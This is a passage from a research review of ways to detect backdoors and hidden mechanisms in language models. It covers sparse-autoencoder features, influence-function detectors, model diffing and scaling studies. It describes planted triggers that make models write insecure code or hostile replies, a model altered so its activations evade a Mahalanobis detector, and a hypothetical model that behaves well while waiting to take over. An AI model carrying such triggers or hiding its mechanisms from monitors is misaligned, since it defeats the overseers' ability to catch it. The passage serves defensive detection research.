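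*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a harmless backdoor in which a trigger makes a language model switch to another language. Removing selected features suppressed the switch, and activating features associated with the trigger made the model answer ordinary prompts in the target language, though mainly when that language was French. The backdoor relied on mechanisms the model already had. Features that represent French output would also be active in any normal French answer, so a detector whose trusted set contained French would not flag them. It would have to flag activity in the features that respond to the trigger.

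A detector could still be useful despite this objection. A different mechanism will often leave some trace in the activations, as it seems to have done on Llama's arithmetic tasks. Sharkey and colleagues say that a detector may not need a deep description of each mechanism if it can identify when an unusual one is active. But they think researchers first need better ways to divide a network into individual mechanisms. Until then, an alarm from a dictionary feature shows that something unusual was present, but not that it caused the output.

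### The dispute over practical use

Doubts about sparse autoencoders extend beyond anomaly detection. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that they were giving lower priority to basic research on them, after testing whether sparse-autoencoder features could help recognise harmful requests. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B using requests, some of them disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and tested the probes on other datasets and held-out jailbreaks.

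An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe limited to one dictionary feature did not fit even the training data. One with about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar cases, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Training the dictionary further on chats closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe on the reconstructed activations also did significantly worse than one on the originals when the data changed, which suggests that the dictionary had lost information about harmful intent.

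These probes learned from labelled examples, so the experiment does not compare anomaly detectors directly. The result is still discouraging, because if a search using labels finds no good feature for harmful intent in a dictionary, a detector that only counts new features is unlikely to do better.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion for probing under difficult conditions. Autoencoder features sometimes outperformed other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to those methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that promising results for the autoencoders kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong alternative. A new anomaly detector's promising results could disappear in the same way if its designers have compared it only with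 weak detectors.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied to the DeepMind team that such experiments do not test whether a dictionary describes a model well. He argued that even with a perfect dictionary, a probe limited to a few features might not generalise better than an ordinary one. He thinks interpretability is mostly valuable for "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition". That is close to the situation of a defender who has only a trusted set. Marks's example was a classifier that used gender as a shortcut when predicting people's professions. Researchers who could read the features removed the ones for gender, without needing data that separated gender from profession. He conceded that deleting gendered words also works well on this task, which makes the example less impressive. Another commenter doubted that developers would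 often lack the data they need, since they could put the same effort into creating it.

A member of the DeepMind team said that most of the interesting uses of sparse autoencoders so far were in discovery and suggesting hypotheses. For example, the team's dictionary features quickly revealed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. Reviewing an alarm would be similar, because a person would be looking for an unexpected reason behind a result. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could find accidental patterns of this kind about as well with simple methods.

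Readable labels are also weaker evidence than they seem. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These scored 0.87 on an automated test of feature interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model through its features. A feature can therefore have a convincing label without the model using it, and a reviewer who dismisses an alarm because the feature's label looks harmless could be wrong.

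### Comparing two versions of a model

Smith and colleagues planned to look next at model diffing, which means comparing the internals of two versions of a model. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) tested two kinds of dictionary on a backdoor planted in SmolLM2-360M, a language model with 360 million parameters. The model wrote code with a security hole when the context mentioned 2024, and safe code when it mentioned 2023. One kind of dictionary, the crosscoder, learns shared features for both versions of the model. The other, the Diff-SAE, learns features of the difference between their activations. Diff-SAEs isolated the backdoor substantially better at all four layers tested.

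They conclude that a backdoor shifts the activations in a certain direction rather than appearing as separate sparse features. If this is true of other models, counting new features is a poor way to look for backdoors. The evidence comes from one type of backdoor in a very small model, but it is consistent with EleutherAI's results on Llama.

A developer who fine-tunes a model can usually compare it with the earlier version. This doesn't help if the backdoor was there before fine-tuning, and some methods also require knowing the trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), for instance, runs a clean model and a backdoored one on the same triggered prompts and selects the features that change most. That can help a developer study a known attack or find related ones, but it cannot catch the first attack.

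### A detector built on common features

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, ETH Zürich, 2026) is the most direct recent test of dictionary features as anomaly detectors. It builds on the observation that similar inputs mostly activate the same features, so a detector can compare a new input with its closest neighbours using only a small part of the dictionary.

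Their simpler version sorts the safe examples into clusters and keeps only the features that are most often active on safe data. It then measures how far a new input is from the centre of the nearest cluster:

$$s(x)=\sum_{j\in M}\left|z_j(x)-\mu_{c,j}\right|$$

where $M$ is the set of features kept and $\mu_{c,j}$ is the average value of feature $j$ in cluster $c$. This almost reverses the original hope for dictionaries. A feature that never appears on safe data is not in $M$, so it adds nothing to the score. The detector instead flags inputs that use familiar features in unfamiliar amounts. The second version adjusts the dictionary slightly for each cluster and scores an input by how badly the adjusted dictionary reconstructs it. A missing feature can then be useful, because an input that the dictionary cannot describe gets a high score.

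Chen and colleagues tested both versions on six models with between 1.5 billion and 26 billion parameters. On each model, the better version beat Mahalanobis distance on plain activations. The gain ranged from 0.003, on Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 26B, to 0.076, on GPT-oss 20B, with no clear trend by size. But choosing the better version after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is. On Gemma, the simpler version scored 0.856, against 0.901 for Mahalanobis distance. On two of the six models, another detector that used no labels also did slightly better than both. A supervised probe scored highest on every model, at 0.972 to 0.993. When Chen and colleagues allowed 1% of unsafe data for calibration, their detectors came close to the best possible performance, so even a few known anomalies may improve detection more than a better dictionary would.

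Detecting unsafe requests is easier than mechanistic anomaly detection because they differ from safe ones in topic and wording, so a detector can succeed just by flagging unusual inputs. The gains would be more relevant if they also appeared on backdoors and on models that developed bad behaviour after the dictionary was trained.

Researchers have built dictionaries for large models. Korznikov and colleagues list Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 among them, both frontier models in their day. It is less clear whether labelling the features can reduce false alarms. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) uses an AI model to label the features behind an image detector's alarms as "anomaly", "distractor" or "uncertain", then strengthens the anomaly features and suppresses the distractors. A language-model detector could use the same step to discount an unfamiliar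 city while keeping the signal from a trigger. This would depend on accurate labels, because mislabelling the trigger's feature as a "distractor" would suppress the signal the detector needs.

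## Can a detector avoid relying on activations?

A model can behave abnormally while its activations look normal, which limits any detector that relies on activations or on dictionary features computed from them. At ICML 2026, Keenan and colleagues presented a detector that does not compare activations. It makes many slight changes to the model's parameters and checks whether the model's confidence in a new output rises and falls with its confidence in trusted outputs. The detector was almost perfect at finding planted backdoors in small language models, but anyone could have recognised those backdoors by reading the output.

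### From training examples to trusted examples

The detector adapts influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to estimate how a fitted model would change if one training example were given slightly more weight. Machine-learning researchers use them to find the training examples behind a particular output, because retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too much compute.

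Let $\ell_i(w)$ be the loss on training example $i$ when the model has parameters $w$. The loss is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Let $\phi(w)$ be the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a new case. The influence of example $i$ on $\phi$ is

$$\text{IF}(i,\phi)=-\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

The gradients $\nabla\phi$ and $\nabla\ell_i$ give the rates at which $\phi$ and $\ell_i$ change with each parameter. The Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Extra weight on one example barely moves the parameters in directions where the loss curves sharply, so the formula shrinks the influence in those directions.

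A Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter, so it is far too large to calculate for a language model. It usually has no inverse either, because many parameter changes leave the loss the same. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid it by sampling many slightly altered copies of the parameters and measuring how the two losses vary together:

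$$\text{BIF}(i,\phi)=-\text{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\,\phi(w)\big)$$

If two examples depend on the same parameters, an alteration that makes one answer less likely will usually do the same to the other.

Keenan and colleagues made two changes to turn this into an anomaly detector. They compare each new case with the trusted set instead of the training data, which a defender may not have. They also measure the loss on the answer the model actually gave, because nobody has labelled the new cases with correct answers. The modified method aims to determine whether trusted examples can account for an output. Christiano's original proposal had the same aim, but he wanted an explanation, whereas this detector uses a correlation.

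### Step by step

The detector first records the unaltered model's answer to every trusted example and every new case. It uses some of the trusted examples to guide how it alters the model's parameters and keeps the rest as a reference set, $D_T$. Each alteration combines a small step that lowers the loss on a batch of the guiding examples, a pull back towards the original parameters, and random noise.

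After each alteration, the detector records the loss on every reference example and every new case. A thousand alterations therefore give each case a trace of a thousand losses. The detection score of a new case $x$ is the average correlation between its trace and the reference traces:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{|D_T|}\sum_{z\in D_T}\text{Corr}(\ell_z,\ell_x)$$

A low score is suspicious. Suppose there are only four alterations and one reference example, with these losses:

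| Case | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Correlation with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference example | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | – |
| First new case | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Second new case | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The first new case mostly follows the reference example, so the model probably handles the two similarly. The second does not follow the reference at all, so the detector flags it. The second case's losses also swing more widely, as Keenan and colleagues often observed in anomalous cases. They use correlation rather than covariance so that the size of the swings doesn't obscure their timing.

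Averaging over all trusted examples is crude for image classifiers, because a normal picture of an aeroplane may have little in common with trusted pictures of frogs. Two variants therefore average within each class and use the highest class average. One of them also lowers the score when two traces differ in their mean or spread. All versions need far more computing than reading activations does, so Keenan and colleagues suggest running the detector only on cases that a less compute-intensive detector has already flagged.

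### Why a hidden mechanism should stand out

The argument for the method distinguishes between sharp and flat directions in the trained model's parameter space. A small parameter change in a sharp direction raises the loss on trusted examples a lot, while one in a flat direction hardly affects it. A backdoor must leave normal performance intact, or ordinary tests would expose it. Keenan and colleagues infer that the backdoor's mechanism must depend mainly on flat directions, while normal answers depend on sharp ones.

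For small alterations, the covariance between the losses on a trusted example $z$ and a new case $x$ is approximately

$$\text{Cov}(\ell_z,\ell_x)\approx g_z^\top\,\Sigma\,g_x,\qquad \Sigma=(\beta H_T+\gamma I)^{-1}$$

where $g_z$ and $g_x$ are the gradients of the two losses and $H_T$ is the curvature of the trusted loss. The settings $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly the trusted loss and the pull towards the original parameters restrain the alterations. $\Sigma$ describes how far the alterations spread, which is further in flat directions than in sharp ones. With one sharp and one flat direction, a trusted example might have the gradient (2, 0) and a backdoored case (0, 3). Every term in the product then contains a zero, so the covariance is zero too.

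Real gradients contain some of both. For such mixtures, the detector works if

$$R^2A>1$$

where $R$ measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with normal gradients than with anomalous ones, and $A$ is larger when the anomalous gradients lie more in flat directions. The left-hand side is the squared ratio of two correlations, normal with trusted and anomalous with trusted.

Keenan and colleagues offer this derivation only as geometric intuition. It idealises the valley as a smooth bowl that curves upwards in every direction, which is not true of neural networks. The condition also assumes that any two gradients have the same sign in every direction.

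Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on an image classifier with about 12,500 parameters, small enough for them to calculate the whole Hessian. They trained it on handwritten digits, then added a backdoor in a second round of training. It took 208 directions to cover 90% of the normal gradients and 1,605 to cover 90% of the backdoored ones, so the backdoor did spread further into the flat directions. $R^2A$ was 1.15, which passes the threshold of 1 but implies that normal cases correlate with trusted ones only about 7% more strongly than backdoored cases do. The real gap may be wider, because backdoored gradients agreed in sign with trusted ones less often than the condition assumes. The researchers acknowledge that larger models may have different geometry.

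The argument is weaker when hidden behaviour shares parameters with normal behaviour. In Filan's day-50 example, the model behaves well in training because it is waiting for a chance to take over. Changing the parameters behind that plan could also change the model's normal answers, so the plan might not lie in flat directions. The first takeover attempt could then correlate with trusted behaviour. Keenan and colleagues did not test such a model.

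### Results on language models

The main tests used Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. The first test used a simple backdoor, in which a fixed tag in the prompt makes the model reply with a short hostile phrase. The second used a contextual backdoor, in which the prompt includes a biography of the user and the model gives the same reply only if it works out from the text that the user is a software engineer. The third used a simple trigger in a model altered so that its internal activity looks normal. Keenan and colleagues also repeated the first test on Llama 3.1 8B.

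They compared their detector with four that read activations and gave all of them the same trusted data. The table gives AUROCs and the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked. The numbers in the first column show how many training examples the model had seen.

| Backdoor and model | Backdoor worked | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
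| Simple, Gemma, 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma, 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma, 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama, 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama, 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| Simple, Llama, 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma, 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Altered to look normal, Gemma, 16,384 | 100% | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

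Functional attribution performed best in every comparison. Its advantage was small on simple triggers that the model had learned well, and largest on the contextual trigger, where Mahalanobis distance was little better than guessing.

The perfect score on the altered model is weaker evidence than it seems. One activation detector, TED, still reached 0.910, so the activations retained some trace of the backdoor. The alteration was also designed to evade Mahalanobis distance, and nobody tried to hide the backdoor from functional attribution. The result shows that a model can evade Mahalanobis distance without evading functional attribution, but it does not support the stronger claim, in Keenan and colleagues' summary for general readers, that the method avoids "assumptions attackers can game".

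A bigger problem is that the backdoored outputs were easy to recognise, whereas a useful detector must also catch ones that look fine. Keenan and colleagues scored only triggered cases that produced the hostile phrase and normal cases that did not, so a simple text search for the phrase would have scored 1.0 in every row. Leaving out failed triggers is reasonable, since they do no harm, though on Llama it removed more than half of the triggered cases at the earliest stage.

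The detector may even have been responding to the wording. It calculates losses on the model's own output, and no trusted output contained the phrase. When Kreer and colleagues applied their influence estimates to Pythia 2.8B, which is similar in size to Gemma 2 2B, the highest-scoring training texts were largely those that shared many words with the new text. Earlier research with classical influence functions found that larger models relied more on abstract similarities, so this problem could shrink as models grow.

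A test on EleutherAI's quirky models avoids the giveaway phrase, because the model answers "True" or "False" for both Alice and Bob. An offline version of the detector separated the two characters perfectly. But the task was addition, and Johnston and colleagues had also reached a perfect 1.0 on that task with plain activations on Llama. The test questions were also no harder than the trusted ones. The population or sentiment task on Llama would be a more informative test, because the model learned those quirks and the online activation detectors missed them.

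### Image classifiers and impure trusted sets

Keenan and colleagues also tested the method on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. They covered 25 combinations of seven attacks and four datasets, with attackers poisoning 5% of the training data. The benchmark's defence effectiveness rating rewards a defence for stopping attacks and penalises it for reducing accuracy on normal images:

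$$\text{DER}=\frac{\text{fall in attack success}-\text{fall in normal accuracy}+1}{2}$$

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 90% to 10% and costs two points of accuracy scores 0.89.

The best online version averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for STRIP, the strongest competing detector. The other two online versions averaged 0.91 and 0.89, so the lead does not depend on choosing the best version after seeing the results. On Tiny-ImageNet, the dataset with the most classes, however, two of the three online versions scored below STRIP's 0.863. Keenan and colleagues also gave each runtime detector the threshold that maximised its rating, which a defender could not choose without examples of the attack.

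When attackers poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the best online version scored 0.63 and the best rival method 0.59, both not far above the score for doing nothing. The offline version reached 0.70. The measure may explain part of the drop, because poisoning so little data can produce a weak backdoor, and a perfect defence scores only 0.65 against an attack that works 30% of the time. The result still matters because Souly and colleagues found that attackers need to poison a smaller share of the data as training sets grow.

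The detector tolerated some contamination of the trusted set. In a test on one image classifier, Keenan and colleagues added examples to this set that contained the trigger the detector was supposed to find. When these made up 1% of the set, the AUROC of the version that averages over all trusted examples fell from 0.984 to 0.979. At 5% it was 0.931. The version that averages within each class started higher, at 0.997, but fell further, to 0.878. Adding examples with a different trigger made almost no difference, presumably because they rely on another mechanism and so don't make the first trigger's mechanism look normal. The small drop at 1% is encouraging, because a rare trigger would probably make up far less than 1% of a real trusted set.

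The detector can also identify images altered to fool a classifier, with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98, and images from outside the training distribution. Keenan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Flagging unfamiliar images is also partly a drawback, because Xu wanted a detector to ignore unusual inputs that the model handles in its normal way.

### Doubts about influence estimates

No independent group seems to have replicated the detector or published a critique of it. Most of the outside evidence is about influence functions in general, and it is mixed. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi found that influence estimates were fairly accurate in small networks but often wrong in very deep and wide ones. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) argues that it remains unclear whether influence functions are fragile, because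 the estimates are hard to test robustly in difficult settings.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran a test much closer to backdoor detection. They took outputs that a trigger had produced in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B and tried to find training examples with the same trigger. With one trigger in the data, three influence estimators succeeded 72–82% of the time. With three or five triggers, the estimators succeeded only 16–52% of the time, while simply comparing activations succeeded 96–100% of the time.

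Keenan and colleagues found the opposite, but the two tests differ. Li and colleagues matched known attacks to poisoned training data, and nobody had tried to make the activations look normal. They also used older estimators, which either approximate the Hessian or ignore it. They blame part of the failure on the Hessian approximation, which sampling avoids.

Sampling can also give less accurate influence estimates. Kreer and colleagues tested how well such estimates predict the effect of retraining a model on different subsets of its data. On a small image classifier, their sampling method matched EK-FAC, a leading way to approximate the Hessian. On Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, the sampling method's best score after a wide search over settings was a correlation of only 0.110 with the real results, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for a plain comparison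 of gradients. The researchers think better sampling will close the gap.

An anomaly detector can work with rougher estimates, because it only needs normal cases to correlate more strongly with the trusted set than anomalous ones do. The sampler Keenan and colleagues chose is also of a type that did well in *From Global to Local* (2025), where Hitchcock and Hoogland compared samplers on a related problem with known answers. However, those tests used simplified linear networks.

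A real defender could have trouble choosing the settings, because without known anomalies there is no direct way to tell whether a choice works. Keenan and colleagues report stable results over a wide range of settings, but they checked this on an image classifier and used different settings for language models. The largest model they tested has 8 billion parameters, and they tried only the simple trigger on it. The results on the contextual trigger and the altered model, where functional attribution had its clearest advantage over Mahalanobis distance, come only from Gemma 2 2B.

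## Would results from small models hold in much larger ones?

It is unclear whether detectors get better or worse as models grow. The main published tests used models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, and Keenan and colleagues leave performance at larger sizes to future work. Nobody seems to have published results from fitting a detector only to trusted examples and using it to look for backdoors in a much larger model. This appears to be true of both open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and frontier models tested inside the companies that built them.

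Some studies of larger models come close to answering this question. Chen and colleagues studied models of up to 26 billion parameters, and researchers at Anthropic studied models of up to 52 billion, but both looked for unsafe or harmful requests, not backdoors. Two other groups studied backdoors in models of up to 24 and 32 billion parameters, but one ran no detector and the other trained its detector on examples of a known attack.

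### Does detection get harder as models improve?

Johnston and colleagues found that their detectors did worse on Llama 3.1 8B than on Mistral 7B, which they consider less capable. They suggest that training on more text might make anomalies harder to detect, but say the difference could also be peculiar to these two models. The models come from different developers, who used different training data, and EleutherAI had developed its methods on Mistral.

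Llama also learned its quirks less well. To measure this, Johnston and colleagues put each question to the model twice, once with an Alice-like name and once with a Bob-like one, and calculated the loss on both characters' answers each time. If $\ell(A,b)$ is the loss on Bob's answer when the prompt names Alice, and so on, then the strength of the quirk is

$$Q=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ell(A,b)-\ell(A,a)+\ell(B,a)-\ell(B,b)\big]$$

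A model that ignores the name scores zero, because the terms cancel. During fine-tuning, the models often learned to answer correctly before they learned to treat Bob differently. Johnston and colleagues decided when to stop training based on the overall loss on held-out questions, and on some tasks that loss rose before the quirk had appeared. Llama's quirks may therefore be weak partly because training stopped too early. Weak quirks can't fully explain the online detectors' failures, though, because those detectors missed the population and sentiment quirks, which Llama did learn.

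Keenan and colleagues did not find the same decline with a simple trigger. Once the models had learned the trigger well, Mahalanobis distance did slightly better on Llama 3.1 8B than on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, while functional attribution did slightly worse. These models also come from different developers.

The clearest evidence that size helps is from 2022, when Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested Anthropic models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. They recorded activations on ordinary requests for help, then tried to identify harmful requests by their distance from that data. Their score was a variant of Mahalanobis distance:

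$$s(x)=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)-(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ keeps only the variance of each activation and ignores correlations. The subtraction removes what is unusual about each number by itself and leaves what is unusual about the combination. Suppose two activations both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. A case at (1, 1) scores about −1, because the two normally rise together, while a case at (1, −1) scores 18.

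Larger models gave better detection, with a best AUROC of about 0.85 in the middle layers of the largest model. Ten examples of harmful requests helped more than size did, raising the AUROC to 0.94 on the largest model and 0.86 on the smallest, which has 4,000 times fewer parameters.

This trend may not apply to backdoors, because harmful requests stand out by their topic, which a larger model probably represents more clearly. A backdoored prompt may differ from a normal one by only a few words, and a larger model also represents many harmless differences that could hide the trigger. Johnston and colleagues tried the score in preliminary experiments on the quirky models but dropped it because it did worse than ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

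More recent work on monitoring also reports better results with larger models. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained monitors on a restricted dataset and tested them on seven sets of alignment failures from outside it. According to the summary from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, combining a safety classifier with Mahalanobis distance and a measure of how improbable the text was raised the share of failures caught from 39% to 45%. The summary also mentions "positive scaling trends across model scales". These monitors include a trained classifier, so the trend could come from better classification without any improvement in anomaly detection.

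### What a scaling study would hold fixed

A proper study would use one family of models with the same design and training data, differing only in the number of parameters. To test Johnston and colleagues' suggestion about training text, researchers would also need models of the same size trained on different amounts of text.

Researchers comparing models of different sizes should train each one until the backdoor trigger works on the same share of prompts, say 95%. In Keenan and colleagues' experiment, Llama learned the trigger more slowly than Gemma, and the trigger became easier to detect as training went on. Giving every model the same amount of backdoor training could therefore easily hide the effect of size.

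The trusted set is harder to equalise across model sizes, because larger models usually have more activations per layer. Mahalanobis distance requires more trusted examples than activations, or the covariance matrix has no inverse. With 5,000 examples, a defender could just about calculate it for a layer of 4,096 activations, but not for one of 8,192 without first discarding some directions. Johnston and colleagues had to discard directions for one of their offline detectors. A study could report results for both a fixed trusted set and one that grows with the layer. The fixed set is closer to a real defender's situation, while the growing set would show whether the anomaly itself becomes harder to detect.

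Researchers should define question difficulty relative to each model, since a question that is hard for a small model may be easy for a large one. They would also have to choose layers by a rule set beforehand, such as always using the middle one, and test several tasks and triggers at each size. On Llama alone, detection with Mahalanobis distance ranged from worse than guessing to perfect across tasks, so a trend from a single task would be weak evidence.

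### Triggers that use normal circuits

Detection could be harder in larger models if their backdoors rely on the same components as their normal behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers had planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from general text. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

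They first looked for the attention heads that carry the trigger's effect. They took 1,000 English passages, split each into a context and a continuation, and translated the continuation. The context was followed by either the real trigger or a fake one, which also consisted of Latin words and had the same length. They then ran the model on the fake trigger but replaced one head's output with its average output on real triggers. The effect of that head is

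$$\Delta=\log p(y\mid\text{fake trigger, head replaced})-\log p(y\mid\text{fake trigger})$$

where $y$ is the first token of the French or German continuation. If the replacement raises the probability of $y$ from 1% to 4%, $\Delta$ is about 1.4. This is the direct test that attribution patching approximates.

To find the heads that normally control the output language, they repeated the procedure without triggers, comparing a context in French or German with the same context in English. They then compared the ten strongest heads from each search using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. By chance, the index would be less than 0.01.

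The shared heads also mostly behaved alike after a trigger and after natural text in the corresponding language. For the head with the most overlap in each model, the average outputs in the two cases had a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Removing the shared heads made German continuations harder to predict, with or without a trigger. For French, it made almost no difference in the two larger models, perhaps because Gaperon was trained on so much French that it has other ways of producing it.

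Lasnier and colleagues conclude that if backdoors from pretraining work through the components a model normally uses, searching for out-of-distribution activations "has a blind spot". This prediction is plausible because the shared heads are also active in ordinary French text, but they did not test it by running a detector.

A detector could still find the backdoor in several places. Between four and seven of the top ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads. The model also has to recognise the trigger before it can switch language, and Lasnier and colleagues found that information about the trigger forms within the first 7.5–25% of the layers. A detector that reads those layers might flag the trigger, though it might also flag other rare phrases. Even the normal French heads are unusual in being active after an English context, and Mahalanobis distance is designed to detect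 unusual combinations. Mahalanobis distance would miss this combination if the trusted set contained many translation requests, since English followed by French would then be normal.

Gaperon would suit the kind of scaling study described above because it has the same types of trigger at three model sizes. Lasnier and colleagues did find one change with size, a rise in the overlap between the French and German trigger heads from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.33 and then 0.43 in the largest. This is weak evidence of a trend, since it comes from only two triggers in one model family. But if larger models do process different triggers in increasingly similar ways, a known backdoor could help defenders find an unknown one.

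### Structure that backdoors share

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues found such similarities among more varied backdoors (*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*). The backdoors' triggers made models obey harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, unlock answers, repeat a fixed phrase, misjudge sentiment, or give unsafe advice to users in a certain country. The researchers compared a clean copy of Qwen3 8B with each of three backdoored copies. Five sparse-autoencoder features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the backdoors.

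These features also affected behaviour, including for backdoors that were not used to find them. Suppressing one feature reduced the success of the sentiment backdoor by 96% and of the country backdoor by 79%. Amplifying another made the model misjudge sentiment on 89% of prompts without a trigger.

To test detection, they trained a classifier on ten features from the jailbreak backdoor, which made the model obey harmful requests, then applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. The published averages include the jailbreak and use the better of two types of classifier for each model. The last column of the table instead gives the average for the five other backdoors that all the models shared, using a random forest for every model.

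| Model | Features in dictionary | Published average AUROC | Average on the other backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 65,000 | 0.784 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3 14B | 16,000 | 0.677 | 0.608 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16,000 | 0.662 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16,000 | 0.740 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16,000 | 0.807 | 0.792 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 0.601 | 0.496 |

Detection shows no consistent trend with model size. It improved from the smaller Gemma to the larger one. Among the Qwen3 models, detection was best at 8 billion parameters, but that model's dictionary was four times as large as the others'. Between 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the dictionaries are the same size, the published average falls slightly and the recalculated average rises. On Llama, the classifier did no better than chance at detecting backdoors that were not in its training data.

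These results don't contradict Lasnier and colleagues. A feature can take part in many backdoors and also in normal behaviour, for example if it helps the model decide whether to comply with a request. A classifier trained on labelled examples of one backdoor can learn which pattern of such features to detect, but a detector with only a trusted set may flag nothing as unusual, because each feature is also active in normal use. Mahmoud and colleagues found that backdoors that cause refusals were harder to suppress, probably because they overlap with the model's legitimate safety behaviour.

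Shared structure would therefore help most if developers instead planted backdoors in copies of their own model and trained a detector on them. They would need a clean copy of the model and known triggers, but they would not need to know the attacker's trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the detector might be able to build a backdoor that avoids the features it monitors.

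### Can planted backdoors stand in for natural failures?

Planted backdoors are easier to obtain than natural failures, and they come with labels because the experimenter knows which inputs contain the trigger. Keenan and colleagues hope that methods developed on planted backdoors will generalise to natural failures.

The comparison between a backdoored model and the model in Filan's day-50 example is reasonable in some respects. Both behave normally until a rare condition occurs, and both must somehow represent that condition and connect it to a change in behaviour. A detector that picks up either of these steps could work on both models.

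However, most of the backdoors in these experiments come from brief fine-tuning, often through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable parameters to a finished model. The resulting mechanism may be more separate from the rest of the network than one that developed over months of training. Gaperon's backdoors are more realistic because the models learned them along with everything else, but their triggers are still arbitrary strings. A model that misbehaves only when it has an opportunity would more likely respond to information it also needs for normal work, such as the date or whether anyone is checking its answers.

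Some natural failures have no rare trigger. Johnston and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Models may learn it because flattery affects the people who rate their answers, even if those people don't realise it. The trusted set would then probably contain sycophantic answers too, so the detector would treat them as normal.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested an "inductive backdoor", a case between a planted and a natural failure in which the model generalises from its training data to behaviour the data never showed. They trained Qwen3 8B on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and earlier years with dishes from other countries. When a later prompt gave a date in 2027 and asked for the world's best intelligence agency, the model favoured Mossad. The five shared features were not strongly active, and changing them did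 not reliably stop the behaviour. Only two features consistently controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel. This is one example in one model, but it suggests that a detector trained on ordinary backdoors could miss inductive ones.

Better evidence would come from testing the same detectors on increasingly natural failures, starting with backdoors added by fine-tuning, then pretrained and inductive backdoors, and finally failures that developers find in their own models. After finding such a failure, a developer could fit each detector to data from before the discovery and check how highly it ranks the bad outputs among normal ones. Backdoors are a useful substitute for natural failures only if the detectors that do best on backdoors also do best on these cases. The developer would need to include failures that people found by accident or from their consequences,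 because failures found by a monitor are likely to be ones that monitors detect easily.

### Access to closed models

Outside researchers can't run most of these tests on closed frontier models. A company that sells access to a model usually returns only the model's text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few words. Detectors that compare activations require access to the network's internals, and functional attribution also requires calculating gradients and changing the parameters. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, which might be enough to plant a backdoor, but the customers still can't see its effect on the activations.

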